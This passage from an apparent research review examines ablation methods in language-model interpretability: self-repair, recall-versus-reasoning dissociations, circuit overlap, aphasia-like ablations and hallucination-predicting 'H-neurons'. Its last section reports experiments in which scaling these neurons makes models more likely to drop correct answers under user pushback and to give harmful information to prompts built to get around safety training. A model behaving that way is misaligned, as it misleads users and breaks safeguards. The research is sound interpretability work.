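Ablating a component changes the input to every later layer, and later components often make up for part of the loss. This *self-repair* makes the ablated component look less important than it was. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the logit lost to ablations in the middle layers.

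The effect also occurs with single heads and ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found. They calculate it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

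Part of this repair is a side effect of the transformer rescaling the residual stream before converting it into an answer. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

An ablation can make heads seem unimportant when other heads make up for their loss. In a newer measurement, Gong and colleagues removed three GPT-2 heads that copy the right name into the answer on the task with Mary and John. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changed this by only 0.28. Eight other heads had made up for the loss, and removing them as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

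Scores from the undamaged model are poor at identifying such back-up heads. The best score Gong and colleagues tried had an AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. When they instead measured how much each head's importance grew after removing the three main heads, the AUC was 0.941. They repeated this with 16 matched sets of random heads in place of the three, and the AUC was only 0.40, so the back-ups' importance grew because of the loss of those particular heads.

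Researchers disagree about what the later components are doing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components already oppose earlier ones, and that an ablation removes this opposition rather than triggering a repair. Suppose one neuron adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron, responding to the first, subtracts 0.7. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In four models judging statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 candidate components and found that 52 opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another on nearly all tokens even without ablation, which fits this account.

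Both accounts cover GPT-2. Gong and colleagues call the back-up heads dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues find seven heads in the same task that already oppose the signal. Both may be partly right, since a head with a weak opposing effect would look nearly dormant. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had attributed 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally suppress the answer, and found that the back-up heads work differently from those two.

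### How self-repair can fake a crossover

Suppose a model relies equally on heads X and Y for both birthdays and syllogisms. Without self-repair, losing either head would cost 40 points on each task. Now suppose that later layers make up for 70 percent of the loss in some cases and none of it in others:

| Head ablated | Birthdays: repaired | Birthdays: points lost | Syllogisms: repaired | Syllogisms: points lost |
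|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 12 | 0% | 40 |
| Y | 0% | 40 | 70% | 12 |

This crossover would wrongly suggest that head X does logic and head Y recalls facts. The two tasks use both heads to the same degree and differ only in their back-ups, as in Chater's example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit.

Self-repair could differ between recall and reasoning in this way, though nobody has shown that it does. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that *induction heads* don't seem to be repaired. These heads continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. McGrath and colleagues measured the 70 percent repair on factual recall. Syllogisms may depend more on copying terms from the premises, and if they do, equal damage would look worse on syllogisms.

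An experimenter can check whether repair by later components caused a crossover by holding those components at their normal activations during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this to the back-up heads they had identified, performance dropped sharply. If the crossover then disappears, repair caused it, but a crossover that remains could still have other causes, such as spoofing.

### Three assumptions from neuropsychology

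Researchers who study patients with brain damage to infer how the healthy mind works usually assume that damage only takes something away, that healthy brains are organised alike, and that undamaged parts work as before.

The assumption that damage only takes something away holds better for ablation than for brain damage in one respect. A patient may spend months learning new ways to do old tasks, whereas a model's weights stay fixed between the ablation and the test. But ablation can also add false information, which is called spoofing, and removing a component that was suppressing the right answer may improve the model's performance. Optimal ablation comes closest to pure removal, though even the best constant may give later layers misleading information.

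Generalising ablation results from one model to others requires the assumption that intact systems are alike, though comparing two ablations of the same model does not. Across the six models that Han and colleagues tested, the pattern of which ablations harmed which tasks was substantially similar but far from identical, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In Guest and colleagues' study, networks with the same design showed different dissociations after different training.

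Self-repair breaks the assumption that undamaged parts work as before, at least in their output. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the later neurons still follow the same rule but receive a different input. If so, the effect of an ablation would be predictable, but their evidence covers only one kind of judgement, read from a single token. The same problem arises in brains, where researchers have far less chance to observe it.

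In other respects, the experimenter has far more control than a neurologist. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know every parameter of a network, can read all its activations at once and can run many interventions quickly. Unlike a neurologist studying strokes, researchers can damage exactly one neuron, undo the damage and repeat the test on the same questions.

Brains may still have better-defined parts to damage than models do. Anatomists can at least name the area a stroke has destroyed, whereas a model's parameters have no obvious meaning and researchers don't agree on which units to study. One neuron may respond to dates in some prompts and to negation in others. Ablating it would impair both recalling birthdays and solving syllogisms, even if the two tasks used different patterns of activity that both included that neuron. Ablating a direction in activation space may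 disrupt one pattern without the other, if the experimenter can find the right direction.

Another disadvantage is that researchers choose which model components to ablate based on their effect on a task. Neuropsychologists also seek out patients with striking deficits, but they can't design the injury.

### Needed for a task, or enough to do it

If accuracy falls after a well-controlled ablation, the model needed the ablated component for the task, but that component might not be able to do the task by itself. For example, a head that marks where a question ends could be necessary for both recalling birthdays and solving syllogisms while containing no facts and no logic. Conversely, if two heads can each supply the right name, the model doesn't need either one as long as it has the other.

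Hanna and colleagues therefore look for *circuits*. A circuit is a small subgraph, usually no more than 5 percent of the model, that can perform a task when everything else is ablated. To test one, they run the model on a question but give everything outside the circuit its activations from an altered version of the question. If the answer stays the same, the circuit is sufficient. Ablating the circuit should then destroy performance, which would show that it is also necessary. Back-ups complicate this test too, because a circuit can explain the intact model well but omit the heads that take over when part of it fails.

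Circuits also allow a more direct test of whether two tasks share a mechanism. An experimenter can keep only the circuit for recalling birthdays and check whether the reduced model can still judge syllogisms. If it can, that is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than one ablation harming both tasks. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the circuit might lack only a small part that syllogisms require.

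Tests of necessity and sufficiency apply to errors as well as abilities. If ablating a component stops a model from inventing birthdays, without making it decline questions it used to answer correctly, the component was necessary for the error. To test sufficiency, the experimenter can record the component's activation while the model invents a date, then insert it into a run in which the model would have abstained. If the model now invents a date, the activation was sufficient to cause the error in that setting. A component that passed both tests for each of two errors, such as invented birthdays and invalid syllogisms, would be a shared mechanism.

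## Experiments that ablate recall, reasoning and language

Researchers have mostly used these methods to study abilities rather than errors. They ablate components that seem to serve recall, logic or grammar, and count how many right answers the model loses. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of recall with reasoning. It reports a double dissociation, but this finding is based on very few questions.

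### Thirty questions of each kind

Fartale and colleagues used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. A typical recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts are puzzles in the style of linguistics olympiads, where the model has to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences.

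They gave these prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, and recorded the activity of its layers, heads and neurons at the last token. They labelled a component as specialised if its activity differed reliably between the two sets of prompts. Then they zeroed or replaced the activations of the specialised components. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
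|---|---|---|
| Recall-specialised | −15 | −2 |
| Reasoning-specialised | −3 | −14 |
| Random, same number | −2 | −2 |

Taken at face value, this result is a crossover. It is also a reversed association if the intact model counts as the third condition, because disabling the recall components lowers both scores, while switching from that ablation to the other ablation raises recall and lowers reasoning.

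But with 30 questions, each one is worth 3.3 points, so a drop of 15 points is four or five questions and a drop of 2 points is less than one. Either the figures must be averages of some kind or the scoring must allow partial credit, and Fartale and colleagues don't explain which. They also don't give the accuracy before ablation.

Suppose it was 80 percent. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the ablation had no effect, and the experimenter used different questions before and after it, the standard error of the drop would be

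√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. A drop of 15 points is then only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least that large roughly one time in seven.

Asking the same questions before and after ablation, as is normal, removes some of this noise, but the evidence is weak even in the best case. Five answers might go from right to wrong and none the other way. If the ablation merely disturbed a few borderline answers, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6 percent. With four changed answers, the probability would be 12.5 percent. The crossover depends on even smaller differences, because it compares the two ablated models with each other. These differ by 12 points on both recall and reasoning, which is between three and four questions each. With 1,000 questions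 of each kind, the standard error in the formula above would be under 2 points.

The reasoning questions are also a problem. A model can answer the one about Paris from memory, without using either premise. Invented place names would prevent this. The Chickasaw puzzles do require reasoning, but the model has to infer a rule from examples, and it can fail at that and still be good at drawing conclusions from stated premises.

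### Active is not the same as needed

Choosing components by their activity can also pick out ones that respond to format or vocabulary, because recall prompts and puzzles differ in these as well as in the ability they test. Fartale and colleagues found that the activity of 583 attention heads, 74 percent of the total, differed reliably between the two sets. It seems unlikely that three-quarters of a model's heads specialise in recall or reasoning.

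Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, show how easily two kinds of input can be told apart from a model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on this activity to distinguish arithmetic from ordinary language, and it made no errors at any layer after the input embedding. But a classifier could also perfectly separate equations written in digits from equations spelled out in words. The first classifier also put school word problems, which need arithmetic, on the language side at every layer. Kisako and colleagues ablated nothing, and they say that an intervention harming only one ability would be stronger evidence.

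Fartale and colleagues intervened on the model, so their case does not rest on activity alone. They are less convincing when they conclude that layers 0 to 6 mainly support recall and layers 17 to 27 handle reasoning. In their own cross-validated list, only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently specialise in reasoning, and the first two are near the start of the model. The 15 recall layers run from 3 to 25 and include 17, 19 and 25, so the supposed reasoning block contains three recall layers and one reasoning layer.

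The abstract also describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the methods section covers only one Qwen model and the conclusion leaves LLaMA and Mistral to future work. The result is what we would expect if recall and reasoning had partly separate components, but it is very weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment with far more questions.

### Deleting what few texts use

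An experimenter can delete part of a model's weights instead of ablating activations. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this to OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. They used the curvature of the loss to find memorised text, so that they could remove it without labelling it first.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss is strongly curved in that direction. Suppose a thousand memorised facts each depend on a different direction. Changing the weights in one of these directions disrupts only one fact, so the average loss over many texts hardly rises. Changing them in a direction that helps with most sentences raises the average much more. The average loss should therefore be more strongly curved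 in directions the model uses all the time than in those it uses rarely.

Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into components and estimated the curvature of each as a product:

Π_ij = λ_i · μ_j

Here μ_j measures how strong the matrix's input typically is along direction j, and λ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's output along direction i. In the feed-forward parts of layers 23, 24 and 25, they kept the components with the highest curvatures until these made up 60 percent of the total, then deleted the rest. If five components had curvatures of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, they would keep the first two.

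The edited model could recite only 3.4 percent of a set of memorised passages exactly, down from 99.9 percent. Its accuracy on other tests, in percent, changed much less evenly:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
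| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.5 | 44.7 |

The two TriviaQA rows are a good control. The edited model could still answer most of the questions when it had an article to read, so it mainly lost stored facts, not the ability to understand the questions. Some of the logic rows are more informative than others. The formal fallacies test, in which the model judges whether an argument is valid, is the closest to a syllogism. But guessing would score 50 percent, and the model was barely above that before the edit, so its score could hardly fall. Scores on Boolean expressions and three-object deduction could have fallen but did not.

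The edit impaired factual recall and spared logic, so this is a single dissociation. Answering Teuber's objection that recall may just be more vulnerable than logic would require another edit that impairs logic and spares facts.

Merullo and colleagues also report results for BalancedSubnet, an existing method that switches off individual weights tied to known memorised passages. It left PopQA at 77.9 percent and lowered formal fallacies to 45.2, while the curvature edit left PopQA at 59.8 and formal fallacies at 52.0. These results are weak evidence of a crossover, because the 7-point gap on formal fallacies is only about 1.5 standard errors on 250 questions and both scores are near chance. BalancedSubnet also left Boolean expressions and three-object deduction within a point of where they started, so there is little sign that it damages logic.

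### Rare facts and wrong sums

Even the single dissociation may reflect frequency of use rather than a split between recall and logic. The curvature edit is designed to delete whatever is used in processing only a few texts. Accuracy changed by at most a few points for the most common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78 percent of its original value for the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. Frequency had the same effect in Bullinaria's networks, which had no separate mechanism for rare items.

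Arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same working before and after the edit, with the correct figures of 20, 80 and 160. The original model added them up to 260, but the edited model got 220, which is a logical error by this report's definitions.

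So one edit made factual recall and arithmetic worse but left Boolean logic alone. Whether this is evidence that recall and reasoning share components depends on whether "reasoning" means arithmetic or logic. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised its sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few other texts need. Either way, a reasoning test that averages scores on sums and syllogisms could hide the difference between them.

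### Circuit overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits, which are sets of connections (edges) between a model's components. Five of their tasks test the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". Five others use language for something else, including naming a country's capital and choosing an end year for a war that began in 1842. In each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance on each task.

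They first measured *circuit overlap*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either:

overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

The median overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks, 0.11 between a language task and a non-language task, and 0.11 between two non-language tasks. If the language tasks relied on one common system, they should overlap much more with each other than with the non-language tasks. Two random circuits that each contained 2 percent of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.01, so these circuits do share more than chance predicts, but not in a way that separates language from everything else.

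An overlap of 0.11 between a recall circuit and a reasoning circuit is not strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because the circuits for almost any two tasks in these models overlap that little. Even naming the capital of a country and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are nearly the same task, had an overlap of only 0.43.

The second measure, *cross-task faithfulness*, tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness as

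F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit intact, and m_∅ is the performance when every activation comes from an altered question. Suppose that a model asked about France prefers Paris to Rome by 4 logits, and that with every activation taken from a question about Italy it prefers Rome by 4. If the capitals circuit alone gives Paris a lead of 2.8, then F = (2.8 + 4)/8 = 0.85. If the experimenter keeps the circuit for verb agreement instead, and the model prefers Rome by 3.9, then F is about 0.01. That circuit contributes practically nothing to finding the capital.

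This measure did reveal a divide between language and non-language tasks. The median was 0.11 between two language tasks and 0.14 between two non-language tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when Hanna and colleagues tried a circuit from one group on a task from the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five language tasks formed a separate cluster. The divide was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

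### Why the two measures disagree

Overlap counts every shared edge equally, while faithfulness depends on how much the shared edges matter. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, whichever 20 they share. Each circuit may perform the other's task fairly well if those edges account for most of the performance on both tasks, but will fail if they contribute almost nothing. Two non-language tasks overlapped no more than a language task and a non-language task did, so the difference in faithfulness probably comes from which edges the circuits shared rather than how many.

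Differences in circuit size also distort measures of overlap. The circuit for verb agreement contained 0.71 percent of a model's edges on average, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contained 3 percent. Their overlap could not exceed 0.24, even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one.

Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit shares some edges, which form a "backbone" of feed-forward layers running through the whole depth of each model. They describe this backbone as the main source of overlap, but the evidence for that is thin. Leaving it out cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

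Hanna and colleagues prefer faithfulness as the measure of a shared mechanism, and they seem right if the goal is repair, because an edge that two tasks share but barely use would not help fix both. But faithfulness can mislead, since a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. Scores across tasks are also low. A circuit that recovers 85 percent of performance on its own task typically recovers 11 to 14 percent on another task from the same group, and almost none on a task from a different group.

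In the grouping by faithfulness, the two capital tasks formed their own pair, separate from the language tasks and from the tasks that require keeping track of a situation, including the war-dates task. This is the most relevant result for recall and reasoning, and we would expect it if factual recall had important components of its own. But the comparison covers only one kind of fact and one formal reasoning task, and that task, comparing two years, is very different from judging a syllogism.

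### Forty-six tasks and four domains

Han and colleagues tested many more tasks and much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20, spanning arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They chose these domains because each corresponds to a known network in the human brain.

The lists of top-scoring neurons (the top 0.1 percent) for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, by the formula Hanna and colleagues used, and the lists for tasks in different domains overlapped by 3.0 percent. This means that two tasks from one domain share about 23 percent of each list, and two from different domains share about 6 percent. Most of the top neurons therefore differ even between tasks in the same domain. But lists drawn at random from the whole model would overlap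 by only about 0.05 percent, so tasks in different domains are not entirely separate either.

The ablations gave a sharper contrast. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9 points on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5. The figures by domain were:

| Neurons ablated | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
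| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Most tasks had about 1,000 questions or more, so sampling error is a minor concern. Language and formal reasoning show a large crossover. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

How separate the domains look depends partly on how many neurons Han and colleagues ablated and by what method. When they ablated the top 5 percent of neurons in one model instead of the top 0.1 percent, the losses rose to 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them, so the ratio fell from about 9 to 2.6. In the same model, swapping in activations from the other version of a question lowered formal reasoning performance by 32.9 points, while replacing the neurons' activations with an average lowered it by only 8.0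 and zeroing them by 6.2. The domains remained distinct with every method, but a swap adds misleading information as well as removing the original, so the largest numbers overstate how much the model needs these neurons.

### Could shared wording explain it?

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary and format. Social questions mention people and feelings, and most physical questions use the same template. The neurons might be responding to these similarities rather than to the reasoning.

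To check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It did fairly well on the language tasks, answering both versions of a question correctly 77 percent of the time. On the three reasoning domains it did so only 3 to 9 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. The tasks grouped only weakly by domain, and nearly all of that grouping came from the language tasks. Without them, the overlap within domains was 1.6 times the overlap across domains, a borderline significant difference. In the large models, with all the tasks included, the ratio averaged 4.4.

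So the wording of the questions does not by itself produce the four domains in a model that can't answer them. This doesn't rule out that wording produces the domains in a model that can, because the attribution scores of a model that can't do the tasks may be mostly noise.

In a second, more direct check on this worry, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts for each pair of tasks were, and tested whether being in the same domain still predicted shared neurons after controlling for that similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the effect was much smaller with the measure based on the meaning of whole sentences (0.14 standard deviations of overlap, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three). Wording probably explains part of the pattern but not all of it.

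### The missing domain

None of the four domains is factual recall. In the language task closest to it, the model must continue a phrase such as "sapphires, and other" with "gems", which tests word meaning. Many of the physical tasks depend on stored knowledge, such as the fact that charcoal absorbs light, but Han and colleagues didn't test separately whether the model knew such facts and whether it could apply them. An ablation that lowers these scores could therefore be removing either the knowledge or the ability to use it. Their crossover between language and formal reasoning shows that large models can have fairly specialised neurons, but not whether recall and logic use different ones.

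The study also treats arithmetic and logic as one domain, while the curvature edit harmed arithmetic and spared logic. The two results are compatible because tasks in the formal domain had an average overlap of 14 percent, which leaves many neurons that serve only arithmetic. But the boundary that Han and colleagues drew to match the brain may not best predict which errors occur together.

### Two kinds of broken speech

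The experiments above start from tasks, but the one in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the way performance breaks down. The researchers looked for ablations that would make a model talk like a person with a particular form of aphasia, such as Broca's, in which speech is halting and fragmentary, or Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense.

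They trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it to recognise the gibberish that damaged models often produce, so that it would not classify gibberish as aphasia. For each model, they zeroed one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by how closely the resulting answer resembled the target class. They then removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target class a probability above one half, and restored any heads whose removal turned out to be unnecessary. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target class. With 101 heads removed, for example, Llama-2-13B could generate a sentence claiming to know Cinderella but could generate the story only in fragments.

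The ablations for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared many heads. In the median case, 54 percent of the heads in the smaller set were also in the larger one, about three times the share expected by chance. The rankings of single heads were even more alike, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. If removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's too.

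This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who would class both kinds of speech as language and expect them to share neurons. But it is a reason not to infer an error's source from its appearance. Fragmentary speech and fluent nonsense involved largely the same heads, even though they look about as different as an invented birthday and an invalid syllogism.

However, when the researchers gave the ablated models other prompts, the targeted type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers, although the models' language was still worse in general. Perhaps each search found heads that matter for fluent text and happened to stop when one answer looked like the targeted type. If so, the shared heads show little about two specific impairments, because the ablations did not produce stable ones. Anyone searching for "confabulation heads" on a handful of questions could make the same mistake.

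The researchers had more success with *steering*, which adds a direction to an intact model's activity. To find the direction for Broca's aphasia, they subtracted the model's average activity on healthy transcripts from its average on transcripts of people with Broca's, and they did the same for Wernicke's. They then tested both on new prompts, with two experts labelling the answers:

| Direction added | Answers labelled Broca-like | Answers labelled Wernicke-like |
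|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

An answer counts if either expert gave it the label. Each direction mostly produced its own type, so this is a double dissociation on prompts not used to choose the settings. But the two directions were nearly parallel, with a median cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 depending on the model and story, where 1 means the same direction. Each was mostly a general aphasia direction. Once the researchers removed that, the small remainders pointed away from each other.

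This closely resembles Chater's example of prawns and peanuts, where two problems share nearly everything and a small difference determines which one appears. Factual confabulation and logical error could be related in the same way, but a study that reported only the table above would not show this.

### Lost answers and invented ones

The experiments on recall and reasoning measure lost abilities. None measures factual confabulation, because none separates false answers from abstentions. Hanna and colleagues compared the probabilities of right and wrong continuations, and Han and colleagues did much the same, so their models could not decline to answer. Fartale and colleagues measured accuracy. After the curvature edit, OLMo's score on TriviaQA fell by 13 points, which could mean 13 more false statements per hundred questions, 13 more admissions of ignorance, or a mix of the two. Sorting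 OLMo's wrong answers by hand would show which, without a new experiment.

A related problem is that these studies begin with questions the model answers correctly. Han and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in both versions, and Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that their models could do. This makes sense for locating an ability, but it can't show whether ablation would correct a wrong answer. Neurons that push an intact model to name a date when it has none stored may contribute nothing to its recall of stored birthdays, so an experiment limited to those birthdays could miss them.

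The only hint that the edit fixed logical errors comes from Merullo and colleagues, who found that accuracy on Boolean expressions rose by 4.8 points. That is about 1.3 standard errors on 250 questions, and it was the largest gain among 27 tasks, so it may well be chance. In their example of the improvement, the model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is false. Both before and after the edit, it wrongly worked out that "False or not (True)" is true. The edited model then joined this to the last "False" with "and" instead of "or", so it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which raises the accuracy score just as fixing a logical error would.

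## Neurons that predict hallucination

Unlike the ablation studies of recall and reasoning, which started from correct answers, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from wrong ones in *H-Neurons*. They looked for feed-forward neurons that contribute more when a model states something false, and found that fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to predict many of the errors. They called these *H-neurons*, for "hallucination".

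Predicting an error is different from causing it. A neuron predicts an error if an experimenter can tell from the neuron's activity that an answer is likely to be false. It helps to cause the error if changing its activity changes how often the error occurs. To localise the error, the experimenter also has to show that no other neurons have the same effect. There is good evidence that H-neurons predict false answers, but much weaker evidence that they cause them, and attempts to localise the errors have mostly failed.

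### From trivia questions to a handful of neurons

Gao and colleagues asked six open models questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times, excluding those it declined to answer. This filter would keep the question about Kalai's birthday, because DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates but all were wrong. It would exclude a question about a cancer drug's target if the model got it right only some of the time.

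Another language model then marked the words in each response that gave the answer, such as the name in "The answer is Paris". For every neuron j and every token t, Gao and colleagues calculated

contribution = ‖h_j,t‖ / ‖h_t‖

where h_t is the vector that the neuron's layer adds to the residual stream, h_j,t is the part of it that comes from neuron j, and the bars denote a vector's length. A neuron that adds a vector of length 2 to a layer output of length 100 has a contribution of 0.02.

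Finally, they trained a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight θ_j and uses the weighted sum of contributions to estimate the probability that an answer is false. To keep the number of neurons small, the training minimised

prediction error + λ · Σ|θ_j|

so every weight other than zero had a price, set by λ. The classifier had to distinguish the words of false answers from the words of true answers and from all the other words in both kinds of response. This discouraged it from choosing neurons that are active in any answer. The neurons that ended up with positive weights are the H-neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier used about nine neurons out of nearly half a million.

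The table shows the percentage of new answers that the classifiers judged correctly. The second figure in each cell is for a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Half the answers in each test were false, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
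| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |

H-neurons predicted hallucination better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons between models and tests. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of a made-up medicine, where H-neurons did worse than both guessing and random neurons.

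The high scores on invented entities may be weaker evidence than they seem, because any confident answer to such a question is false and the truthful responses were presumably refusals. Distinguishing answers from refusals could be easier than distinguishing true answers from false ones, which might be why a classifier using random neurons in Mistral-7B scored 80.9 percent. The results on biomedical questions are better evidence because the classifier was trained only on general trivia.

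### Turning the neurons up and down

To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models ran. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples their activity. They then measured how often the models

- answered questions with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats
- adopted false information from a passage in the prompt
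- abandoned a right answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right"
- gave harmful information when a prompt tried to get around their safety training.

All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though some of the curves went up and down. The average increase was about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 7 to 9 points over the whole range.

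Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons drive *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the result is false or unsafe. On this reading, a model invents a birthday for the same reason that it gives in to a user who wrongly objects, which is to provide what the conversation seems to call for.

Strikingly, neurons chosen on trivia questions affect all four behaviours. But Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons only for prediction, so scaling random neurons might also have produced some of the increase. None of the four tests counts false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the experiment links H-neurons to compliance, and extending that link to factual confabulation is an inference.

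The classifiers also predicted false answers in the base models, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. This makes it harder to describe the neurons' role as "compliance", because base models are trained to continue text rather than to satisfy users. Perhaps these neurons come to favour a plausible continuation over an admission of ignorance during pretraining, and this looks like compliance once the model has become a chatbot.

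### Testing beyond trivia

The tests of prediction all used short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search for predictive neurons on six tests, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They applied the classifier from each test to the other five. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on new questions from their own test but only 0.563 on the others.

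Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons. But their tests differ in format as well as in subject. In TriviaQA, the model answers in its own words. In the other five tests, it chooses from a list: the legal holding that fits a case, the answer to a school science question, the tone of a sentence about finance, whether an act is wrong, and whether a piece of code has a security flaw. A model that misjudges the tone of a sentence makes an error without inventing a fact.

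Format could also explain some of the detailed results. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722, and these are the only two tests in which the model picks from four or five written answers. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured logical inference, which would matter a great deal here if true.

Some classifiers did much worse than chance on a new test. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.563 on code and 0.210 on moral judgements. Reversing its predictions would have given 0.790 on the moral questions, so it carried more information about moral errors than about the errors it had trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi take such cases to mean that some neurons help in one domain and hurt in another. Both tests have two possible answers, so a simpler explanation may be that the model's mistakes are mostly wrong "yes" answers on one and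 mostly wrong "no" answers on the other. Neurons that track "yes" would then predict errors on the first test and right answers on the second.

Their contribution score is also different. They calculate

score = a_j · ‖w_j‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is the vector it adds to the stream when its activation is 1. This lacks the original's division by the layer's total output. If a layer is twice as active on one prompt as on another, every neuron's score doubles, even though its share of the output is the same. Long legal extracts and short trivia questions could easily differ in this way, which might make transfer worse.

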